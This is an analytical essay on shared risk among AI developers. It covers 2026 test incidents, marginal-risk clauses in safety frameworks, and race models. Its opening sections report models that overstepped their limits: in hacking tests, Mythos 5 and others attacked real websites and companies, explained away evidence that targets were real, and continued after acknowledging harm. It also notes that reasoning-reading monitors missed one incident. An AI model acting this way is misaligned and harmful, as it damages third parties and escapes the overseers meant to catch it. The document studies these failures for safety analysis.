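If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same tendency to do this, a split at least this lopsided towards Mythos 5 would occur by chance about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but one agent left messages, accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than nine independent runs would be.

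In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed this up for AISI by recreating the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even when it stated, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other providers showed similar results. Attack rates probably differ a lot between models. When Anthropic replayed the July incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

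Models from a single developer can differ widely as well. In September, Anthropic described a similar simulated task in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. So a failing in one developer's model is a good reason to look for it in other models, but it doesn't reliably predict how often they will show it.

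Developers may also share a weakness in how they catch such behaviour. Anthropic found that monitors which read a model's written reasoning would have missed an earlier incident with Mythos 5, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the incident as having no real stakes. Other developers' monitors of this kind probably have the same weakness.

### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google announced separately that their models had entered outside systems during tests. Most of the incidents involved one contractor, Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models for security risks. Irregular confirmed in September that all four companies had disclosed breaches from the same issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). The separate announcements had made it look as though four developers had each lost control of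 a model.

| Models | Date | Test environment | Route to the internet | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (early version) | January | Irregular's | Left open by mistake | Entered third parties' systems |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | From April | Irregular's | Left open by mistake | Entered three organisations; malicious code ran on 15 systems |
| Google's Gemini | May | Irregular's | Left open by mistake | Entered three companies' systems |
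| One OpenAI model and one Meta model | Public by 7 August | Irregular's | Left open by mistake | Hacked a real website and an outside service |
| OpenAI's models | Public on 21 July | OpenAI's own | Broke out of the test | Entered Hugging Face's systems |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 to 28 July | AISI's own | Open on purpose | Attempted attacks; no harm found |

OpenAI appears in three of these rows, but the cases differ. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against treating the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's incident with Irregular as the same kind of incident, because the models broke out of the first test, while the second already had an open way out.

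#### The contractor

The incidents at Irregular's clients would not have happened without Irregular's mistake. If the test environments had been cut off from the internet, as the models were told, nobody outside would have noticed anything. Anthropic takes the same view of its own four cases, which all happened in tests built by the same partner.

It is less clear whether the incidents came from a single mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to one test scenario, in which the made-up name of a target company happened to match a real web address. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in three different scenarios, only one of which involved a matching name. The Anthropic cases had the open connection in common. Constantin also dates the incidents to May, which fits Google's case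 but not Anthropic's, the earliest of which happened in January. The incidents probably involved "the same issue" in the sense of the same type of mistake, rather than a single event.

Constantin argues that one badly configured test shows a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four labs losing control of four models would show something about what models can do. On this view, a model that hacks a company it mistakes for part of an exercise is carrying out its assigned task. Irregular likewise sees the incident as showing nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website's security was so weak that most frontier models could have broken in.

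#### The models' training

In July, Anthropic largely agreed, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September, it had instead concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case and made it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's reversal deserves some weight because a company has good reason to prefer an explanation that blames a contractor.

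AISI's test is better evidence still, because Irregular had no part in it. Mythos 5 went after real targets there too, so the contractor can't be the whole explanation. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, says that Irregular made the error and that the models then made things worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

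A shared flaw in the developers' training methods is harder to establish. Anthropic searched its own training data and found no definitive root cause, though it found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. Anthropic couldn't trace the behaviour to a particular method even with full access to its own records, so outsiders can't assume that Meta and Google use the same method and got the same result.

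The developers' models also faced similar tests. OpenAI, Irregular and AISI were all running hacking tests, in which the model's task is to attack systems. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and left internet access on, and it describes both choices as common practice in the field. It also admits that errors in some of its instructions led agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. A model from a fifth developer might well misbehave under those conditions. The incidents are much weaker evidence about how the same models behave on ordinary tasks, such as drafting a letter.

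#### Chance

Chance may explain much of why some of the four companies had more incidents than others, though it can't explain why all four had the same problem with the same contractor. Anthropic's July review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company with 100,000 runs would expect about four, and a company with 10,000 would have a 65% chance of none. Counting incidents without counting runs would make the company with more runs look more dangerous, even if both companies' models were identical.

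Chance also affects how safe a model looks once it is inside a real system. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes Google as saying that its model stopped in all three cases. Anthropic's research model also stopped when it identified its target as real, and in July the company found this somewhat reassuring. But when Anthropic later replayed the run, the model carried on attacking in most of the replays, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

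### Updating from one developer's failure to another's

Suppose that one developer finds a serious failing in its model. The cause may be something all developers share or something peculiar to this one, and at first the two seem equally likely. If the cause is shared, a second developer's model has the failing with a probability of 60%. If it is individual, the probability is 5%. (All these figures are illustrative.) Should the second developer then find the same failing, Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of a shared cause:

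(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 92%

The second developer's result also changes the estimate for a third. Before anyone had looked at the second developer, the third had a 32.5% chance of having the failing. If the second turns out to have it, the third's chance rises to 56%. If the second developer looks properly and finds nothing, the probability of a shared cause drops from 50% to 30%, and the third developer's chance of having the failing drops to 21%.

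The 92% applies only if we chose the second developer before knowing the result. But people usually hear about a second failure at whichever company it happens. With eight other developers, there is a 34% chance that at least one has the failing even if there is no shared cause. Learning only that some other developer has it therefore raises the probability of a shared cause to about 75%.

The number of developers that looked matters even more. If all eight search and only one finds the failing, the probability of a shared cause falls to 3%, because a shared cause should have shown up in about five of them. If three of the eight find it, the probability is 96%. A newspaper report that a second company has the problem could be true in either case.

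The calculation also assumes that both developers have the same failing. Irregular's error could not have caused the Hugging Face attack, which happened in OpenAI's own test. Anthropic had looked for one kind of problem and found a somewhat different one. In late July 2026, someone who had read OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face and then Anthropic's about its own three incidents might still have concluded that a shared cause was 92% likely. The two companies' incidents with Irregular would have been a much better pair for the calculation.

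Once we know about the contractor, further break-ins by its clients' models are weaker evidence that the developers share a training flaw, because an open connection makes a break-in more likely with or without one. Suppose a model in Irregular's environment would break in with 60% probability if developers shared a training flaw and 40% if they didn't. Starting again from even odds, a second client's break-in would raise the probability of a shared flaw only to 60%.

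### Safer banks and a riskier system

Each developer had good reasons to hire a specialist tester, but problems arose because several depended on the same one. Banks can get into a similar position by diversifying their investments, which is normally prudent.

Suppose that two banks can each survive losing 15% of their money, and that there are two kinds of loan. Each year, each kind has a 10% chance of losing 20% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 60%, independently of the other kind.

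| | Each bank's chance of failing | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different kind of loan | 12% | 1.4% |
| Each bank holds half of each kind | 5% | 5% |

A bank that holds both kinds of loan loses only 10% when one kind has a bad year, so it survives. It fails only if both kinds have a bad year or either has a disastrous one. But the two banks now hold the same loans, so they always fail together. Diversifying has more than halved each bank's risk of failure but more than tripled the risk that both fail.

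A supervisor who examined each bank separately would approve of the change, but one responsible for the whole system might not, because an economy can usually cope with losing one bank more easily than with losing all of them. Economists call the system-wide approach macro-prudential supervision. Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013), in *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, write that the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 solidified the consensus in its favour. In their study, diversification became harmful once about 2% of the shocks came from a distribution prone to extreme losses like those in the example's disastrous years.

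According to *Systemic risk prevention policies targeting systemically important banks*, much of the work on protecting the financial system even after the financial crisis focused on individual banks that were too big or too connected to fail, and less of it on the pattern of connections between banks. AI has a similar imbalance, since each safety framework covers one developer and nobody publishes an equivalent for what developers have in common.

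Insurance may be a closer parallel to AI than banking is. *A simulation of the insurance industry* deals with insurers that rely on the same risk models. If a model underestimates hurricane damage, every insurer that uses it will be short of money after the same storm. Insurers with similar investments may then all have to sell the same assets at once, which can make the shortage worse. Likewise, AI developers that use the same test for a dangerous capability would all miss whatever the test fails to detect.

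Much of the research on financial networks is about contagion, in which one bank's failure causes losses at the banks it owes money to and can make them fail too. AI developers mostly don't lend to one another, so these findings apply to them less well than the findings about banks that hold the same investments.

A shared supplier does have one advantage, because a single repair can protect every developer that uses it. Irregular says it fixed the problem before the first public disclosure, and that fix covered all its clients. Recklessness in the models is harder to fix, because each developer has to train it out of its own models.

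A supervisor who inspected the four developers separately in the spring of 2026 would have found that each used an outside specialist to test its models, and would probably have counted that in their favour. The supervisor would have had to compare the developers' lists of contractors to notice the danger of their relying on the same one. The public still doesn't have a complete list of Irregular's clients. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on 7 August that the company had declined to say whether any other clients were affected, and Google was named six weeks later.

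## Measuring one developer's risk against its competitors'

A supervisor who inspects developers one at a time can also miss a danger that none of them counts as its own. Suppose nine companies each release a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon. Each can truthfully say that its model adds little danger because the other eight would exist anyway, but this does not reduce the danger from all nine together.

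### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The absolute risk of a model is the whole risk it poses, including harm that another model would have made possible anyway. Its marginal risk is what it adds to a stated baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk at the baseline

The result depends heavily on the baseline. In the table, a new model gives attackers enough help to bring the annual chance of a biological attack to 2.5%. All the figures are invented.

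| Baseline: the best help attackers would otherwise have | Chance of an attack at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 1.5 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 1.2% | 1.3 points |
| The developer's previous model | 2.0% | 0.5 points |
| A competitor's model | 2.4% | 0.1 points |

The no-AI baseline comes closest to measuring absolute risk, because it doesn't subtract what other models make possible. It also doesn't change as models improve, which makes it useful for defining danger levels. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as the baseline for its misuse thresholds. A baseline of models from an earlier year works in much the same way. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as the baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which depends on whether a model could replace a scarce specialist whom a team would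 otherwise have to recruit.

By comparing a new model with the developer's previous one, engineers can see what has changed and whether the existing safeguards are still likely to be enough. Comparing it with a competitor's model shows only how much worse things would get if the company released it now. That is useful to know before a release, but the baseline rises whenever any competitor releases something more dangerous, so a model that looks risky now can look harmless a few months later without having changed.

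Marginal risk is popular partly because it is easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London. Researchers can more easily give one group of novices a model and another only a search engine, and see which group gets further.

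Other industries also use marginal risk, but seldom to justify relaxing safety measures. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art, which stops standards from falling. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

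### What the safety frameworks allow

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024, and the other five companies published their own clauses between February and April 2025.

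The count of six includes very different clauses. Amazon asked whether a model gave more help than publicly available research or existing tools, which may or may not include other companies' models. Microsoft's comparison explicitly included open-weight models. Meta's critical threshold applied only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this would put two equally dangerous models from different companies below the threshold, but Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies it.

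Three of the companies' current frameworks show how the idea has developed.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July no longer has a clause letting the company lower safeguards it has promised. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could reduce if competitors did less. They say it now starts from weaker ones and promises to go further only if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever anyone else does.

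The comparison can also raise Anthropic's standards. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay while doing so.

OpenAI has the most explicit clause. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

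Under the framework, OpenAI's internal advisory group also considers the risk already coming from other companies' models when it judges whether the safeguards on any new model are sufficient. None of the three conditions applies to that judgement, so a competitor's weak safeguards could influence a decision without OpenAI invoking its marginal-risk clause.

These terms may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the critical level for hacking.

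Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, lists the safeguards on other public models among the factors to consider before releasing a model that outsiders could misuse. The company reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. The framework does not list this factor for models that might act against their developer's intentions. For security against theft, however, Google allows comparisons with other models for both kinds of model.

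### The argument for matching a less careful competitor

A developer can justify lowering its safeguards because of a competitor only if the competitor's model is as capable as its own, the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and matching them would therefore add little to the total risk.

The argument is strongest when the competitor's model is open-weight. If anyone can download a model that knows as much biology as the company's own and has no working safeguards, a terrorist whom the company refuses can use that model instead. The company's classifiers still cost money and turn away some students and doctors with harmless questions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If a safeguard prevents no harm, the company could make people safer by spending the money on research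 or on preparing defences.

Some biologists similarly argue that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk. Williams and colleagues point out that these laboratories, unlike frontier AI companies, work under strict regulatory oversight. They still find the basic intuition reasonable, and it seems hard to deny when a model without safeguards is easily available.

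#### Is the competitor's model as capable?

Companies find it difficult to measure risk even in their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections because it could not yet rule out that the model needed them. A competitor's announcements are less reliable than a company's own tests because they may omit important results or exaggerate performance.

Even if developers agree on a measure, their results may not be comparable. OpenAI proposed in late 2026 to base capability limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

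If a company overestimates the risk from a competitor's model, it may lower its own safeguards because it believes that model already makes a harm possible. Its own model would then be the first to make that harm possible.

#### Are the competitor's safeguards weaker?

A tester can download an open-weight model and test how easily it helps with a dangerous task. Closed models are harder to assess because outsiders can't see much of their protection. For example, a request that gets an answer may still alert a monitoring team, which later closes the account. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, and two different techniques can protect equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

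InfoCom reports that OpenAI cited its recent pause in training its most capable models as an example of a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. A company without that knowledge can hardly "rigorously confirm" that a closed competitor's safeguards are weaker.

Having many competitors makes mistakes more likely, for the same reason as in the unilateralist's curse. If eight competitors all have safeguards as good as the company's own, and each independently has a 16% chance of looking much weaker, there is a 75% chance that at least one will. If the company is allowed to respond to the weakest competitor it can find, it will therefore often respond to its own error. Commercial pressure is likely to make this worse, since a company that wants to cut costs has a reason to think badly of its competitors' safeguards.

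#### Would matching them add little to the total?

For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues give three conditions that would have to hold. They consider the first two questionable and the last unlikely.

- **Awareness:** bad actors know about the competitor's riskier model.
- **Low switching costs:** they can move to it with little trouble.
- **No complementarities:** using both models gives them no advantage over using one.

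The misuse of Claude Code in 2025 suggests that attackers don't always move to the least protected model. If 70 of 100 would-be attackers use a competitor's model that blocks half of them, and the other 30 know only the company's model, which blocks 99%, about 35 attackers get help. If the company lowers its safeguards to the competitor's level, 50 get help. If it follows a rule like OpenAI's and stays slightly stricter than the competitor, blocking 60%, 47 get help. Requiring safeguards to stay stronger than a competitor's therefore does not by itself keep the total from rising, which makes OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk very important.

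The condition about complementarities can fail even if everyone knows both models. One model may be better at planning an attack and another at writing the code, so an attacker with both could do things they couldn't do with either one alone.

The argument is much weaker for *accidents*, because someone who gets bad medical advice from one chatbot is no safer if another chatbot gives worse advice. In the earlier example, a large developer's models caused 50 cases of serious harm a week, and those of a small, less careful competitor caused five. If the large developer adopted the competitor's standard, its rate of harm would be ten times higher, and the total would rise from 55 cases a week to 505.

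Models that act against their developers' intentions don't replace one another, so a second equally risky model nearly doubles the total risk. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models could also make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code. Google DeepMind considers competitors' safeguards for misuse but not for misalignment, which fits this difference between the two risks. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause doesn't separate the two, but its condition about overall risk should lead to the same result if the company applies it carefully.

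That condition is also hard to apply because OpenAI did not put a number on "meaningfully", just as Anthropic did not put one on the "small" increase in its earlier policy. Two people could agree on the size of an increase and still disagree about whether the policy allowed it.

### How small increases add up

Suppose that each new release raises the total risk by 1% of its current level. Almost anyone would call that small. But after fifty releases the total is

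1.01^50 ≈ 1.64

times what it was, an increase of 64%. Nine developers would get there after about six releases each. Every one of them could truthfully report that its latest model had raised the risk by only 1%, because each would be measuring from a baseline that the previous releases had already raised. Anyone who measured the fiftieth release from the original baseline would see the full 64%.

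Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, warned in 2025 that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to such "risk creep". The Forum suggested that harmonised practices might help but did not say what those should be. European rules allow some reasoning based on marginal risk, at least for security measures.

Standards can also drop suddenly. If one company abandons its safeguards and the others are allowed to respond to whichever company is weakest, that company in effect sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the competitor is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. If every company made the same promise and judged its competitors accurately, the decline would stop at the weakest company's standard.

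The developers would keep lowering their safeguards if they judged each other's inaccurately. Suppose two developers each block 90% of dangerous requests. Each underestimates the other's figure by ten points and is willing to go down to five points above its estimate. The first thinks the second blocks 80%, so it goes down to 85%. The second then thinks the first blocks 75%, so it goes down to 80%. After one more move each, they are at 75% and 70%, even though both have honestly tried to stay stricter than the other throughout. Sharing information about safeguards, as OpenAI's clause requires, would reduce this danger by making the estimates more accurate.

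### Harm to which nobody adds anything

The most extreme version of the problem can arise even if no one makes errors or raises the risk in small steps. Suppose that three developers have each released an equally dangerous model. The annual chance of a certain attack is 3% if at least one of the models is available and zero if none is. Withdrawing one model doesn't change that chance, because attackers can use the other two. Each developer's marginal contribution is therefore zero, and so is their sum, although the industry is responsible for the full 3%.

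Philosophers call an outcome like this *overdetermined*, because it has more causes than it needs. The first developer to release its model raised the risk from zero to 3%, but once the other two have released theirs, it can use the same excuse as they do, because withdrawing its model would not lower the risk.

Derek Parfit examined this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on five mistakes in moral mathematics. In one of his examples, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter makes a difference to whether the victim dies. If we judged an act only by its own effects, neither shooter would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

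Parfit held responsible only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the example of the AI models, that group is all three developers. It does not include a fourth developer whose model is too weak to help with the attack. Parfit also thought it a mistake to ignore an act's effects because they are too small to notice, and this applies to the fifty increases of 1%.

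Courts have faced similar cases in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the other four mines would have made the worker ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five operators liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar liability, especially a company that had recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and then weakened them because of a competitor, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

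*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the best-known English asbestos case, is a less exact parallel. Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and nobody could prove which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords decided that an employer could be liable for materially increasing the risk. That rule solves the problem of not knowing which cause was responsible, but a developer accused of adding to an overdetermined harm would say that it had not increased the risk at all.

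The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, offers a way to divide such a harm. It imagines the developers releasing their models one after another, records what each adds at its turn, and averages the result over every possible order. Three developers can release in six orders. Each comes first in two of them, when it adds the full three points, and adds nothing in the other four:

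(2 × 3 + 4 × 0) / 6 = 1

Each developer is therefore responsible for one point, a third of the total harm. The three shares add up to the total, unlike the marginal contributions. A company with a harmless model would get a share of zero.

The Shapley value is less useful for predicting the effect of a decision. Suppose that one developer's model creates a 3% risk, a second developer's strong safeguards keep its own at zero, and attackers always choose the most helpful model. The first developer's share is three percentage points. If the second developer weakens its safeguards until its model alone would create a 2% risk, the total stays at 3%, but the first developer's share falls to two points and the second's rises to one. Responsibility has shifted from the first developer to the second, even though the first improved nothing and the second did not make an attack more likely. A court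 or compensation fund might want that result, but a company deciding where to spend its safety budget would learn more from the marginal figure.

Defenders of competitor-relative clauses can fairly say that a company controls only its own models, and that withdrawing them prevents nothing if the other two companies' models will stay available anyway. But all three companies can reason this way, each treating the other two as beyond its control. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that keeps in mind the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to avoid those risks alone, but the developers could avoid them by acting together, and so could a government that can regulate all of them.

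A developer's claim that it adds little risk is therefore poor evidence that the industry is safe. Nine developers could all make this claim truthfully, and the total risk could still be almost any size. When a developer compares its model with competitors' models, the claim may even be bad news, because a dangerous model can add little risk only if other models already pose much of the same danger.

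### What Anthropic's rules prevent

Anthropic has the most detailed rules for this kind of argument. Its policy requires the company to analyse, in each Risk Report, the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if it adds little to the risk competitors have already created.

Anthropic has further duties if it decides that AI systems like its own are creating a high absolute risk across the industry but justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its judgement, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

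Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

These rules make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use a competitor's conduct as an excuse. Readers of an honest report would learn if the absolute risk was high, which a statement about marginal risk alone could hide. Reporting absolute risk every three to six months should also expose risk creep, provided that Anthropic uses the same scale each time. This year, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from very low to low, a change that a comparison with competitors could have hidden.

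Williams and Freund think openness of this kind is better than a pledge with an escape clause. A company that had promised to pause unless its marginal risk was small would have a reason to argue that the risk was small even if it wasn't. A company allowed to continue after admitting that the risk is high has less reason to play it down. But they warn that a report justifying release despite an unacceptable risk would alarm the public less than a pause would.

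Anthropic still decides for itself whether the industry's absolute risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major or minor role. It may also lack good information about its competitors, a problem it acknowledges in the policy when discussing its related commitments to match them. An outside review could catch mistakes, but relying on marginal risk does not automatically trigger one. The policy requires one only when a report covers extremely capable models and is heavily redacted, or when the Trust asks for it.

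Even so, Anthropic's procedure for approving such a decision is clearer than Google DeepMind's. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, the framework's governance section does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Having the Board and the Trust approve models adds people who could refuse, but the policy doesn't set a level of risk at which they must. They could correctly conclude that stopping one company would barely reduce the danger, and so approve a model even though they considered its absolute risk far too high. Directors at two other companies could approve equally dangerous models for the same reason.

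## How one developer's caution affects the others

Directors who approve a dangerous model because stopping one company would achieve little are assuming that the other companies would carry on as before. The formula for the chance of at least one failure depends on the same assumption. But small reactions by competitors can matter as much as the decision they are reacting to. If one of nine developers with a 1% risk each shuts down, that chance falls from 8.6% to 7.7%, but only if the other eight stay at 1%. If each of the eight lets its risk rise to a little over 1.1% in response, the benefit disappears. If each cuts its risk by an eighth instead, the benefit roughly doubles.

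### Imitation, displacement and racing

Competitors may copy a precaution. Amodei says this often happens through hiring. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. thezvi likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Other companies would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

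Caution can also move users to a less careful competitor. In the earlier example, a large developer with 500 million weekly users caused 50 cases of serious harm a week, and a small one with 5 million users and a rate ten times as high caused five. If the large developer halves its rate with a safeguard so strict that 10% of its users leave for the small developer, the total rises from 55 cases a week to about 78. The safeguard increases total harm if more than about 5% of the large developer's users move. This example is probably a worst case, since many of those who left would choose another large developer with similar safeguards.

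A company that stops training may lose researchers who want to work on the newest models, but Anthropic's reputation for responsibility has also attracted many people. This could do harm, though, if Anthropic draws the people who care most about safety away from other companies.

Finally, competitors may speed up to overtake a careful company while it delays, or cut their own precautions because they fear that other companies will cut theirs.

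### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. The race works as follows:

1. Chance gives each team an ability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
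4. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

What the teams choose depends on what they know. Suppose everyone knows everyone's ability, and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up will therefore stay behind only if

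*s* ≤ Δ / *e*

and the leader chooses the highest level of safety that satisfies this, up to 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader takes only 20% of full precautions, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

In another version, no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Each of the *n* teams then chooses *s* = *μ* / (*ne*), again up to 1. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own ability. The table gives the chance of disaster in the two extreme cases, with abilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 0.5.

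| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everybody knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 9 | 78% | 80% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, whether or not the teams know each other's abilities. When nobody knows where they stand, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the team is harmed by its own unsafe AI only if it wins, which happens less often in a crowded race, so it has less reason to be careful. When abilities are known, the best team in a crowded race is usually only narrowly ahead of the next, so it has less room to be careful without losing its lead.

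More surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' abilities makes the race more dangerous. In this example, two teams that know nothing about either team's abilities take full precautions, while two that know each other's abilities run a 42% risk, because a leader who knows the race is close cuts precautions to stay ahead. The model provides no similar reason to keep safeguards secret.

Suppose two teams in the model have abilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the leader refuses to race, publicly committing to full precautions. The runner-up can now win while taking almost 90% of full precautions, so the risk falls from 80% to just over 10%. But if a third team has an ability of 0.7, the runner-up has to compete with that team, and the risk stays at 80%. If the third team is only 0.05 behind the runner-up, the risk rises to 90%. One team's restraint can therefore greatly reduce the risk, leave it unchanged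 or increase it, depending on how close the remaining teams are in ability.

#### When better safety techniques increase the risk

When somebody finds a better safety technique, developers can use it to take more risks, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race for a risky technology and find that technical progress on safety can sometimes make a disaster more likely for this reason.

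In a simplified example, rushing would earn a developer 10 units of profit, and a catastrophe would cost it 60. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if it rushes and 1% if it works carefully. The expected loss from rushing is 12, which is more than the profit, so the developer works carefully. A new technique then halves both risks. The expected loss from rushing falls to 6, so the developer rushes, and its risk rises from 1% to 10%. If two developers do this, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 2% to 19%.

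This doesn't happen with every technique. A technique that cut the risk of rushing to 0.5% would leave everyone safer even if every developer rushed. The danger comes from techniques that reduce the risk enough to encourage developers to rush, but not enough to make rushing safe.

#### What the models leave out

*Racing to the Precipice* describes a race that one team wins outright, but real AI companies release models within months of one another and share the market. In the paper, precautions only slow a team down. They can't attract customers or recruits, and other teams don't copy them. The teams can't negotiate, and no government can stop them. Disaster comes only from the winner's finished AI, whereas the Hugging Face attack came from models that were still being tested.

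The model leaves out imitation, which makes it too pessimistic about careful developers. It also treats safety as a single choice, which may make it too optimistic, because a real company has to resist the temptation to cut corners each time it develops an AI system. The percentages in the table are therefore not estimates of actual AI risk. The model is more useful for identifying the factors that matter: how close the competitors are, how much they mind losing, and how much speed they gain by cutting corners.

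### Anthropic's argument against pausing alone

Anthropic made a similar argument when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and kept the argument in version 3.4, which took effect in July. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to making its own models acceptably safe whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic now argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. It says the world could end up less safe if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

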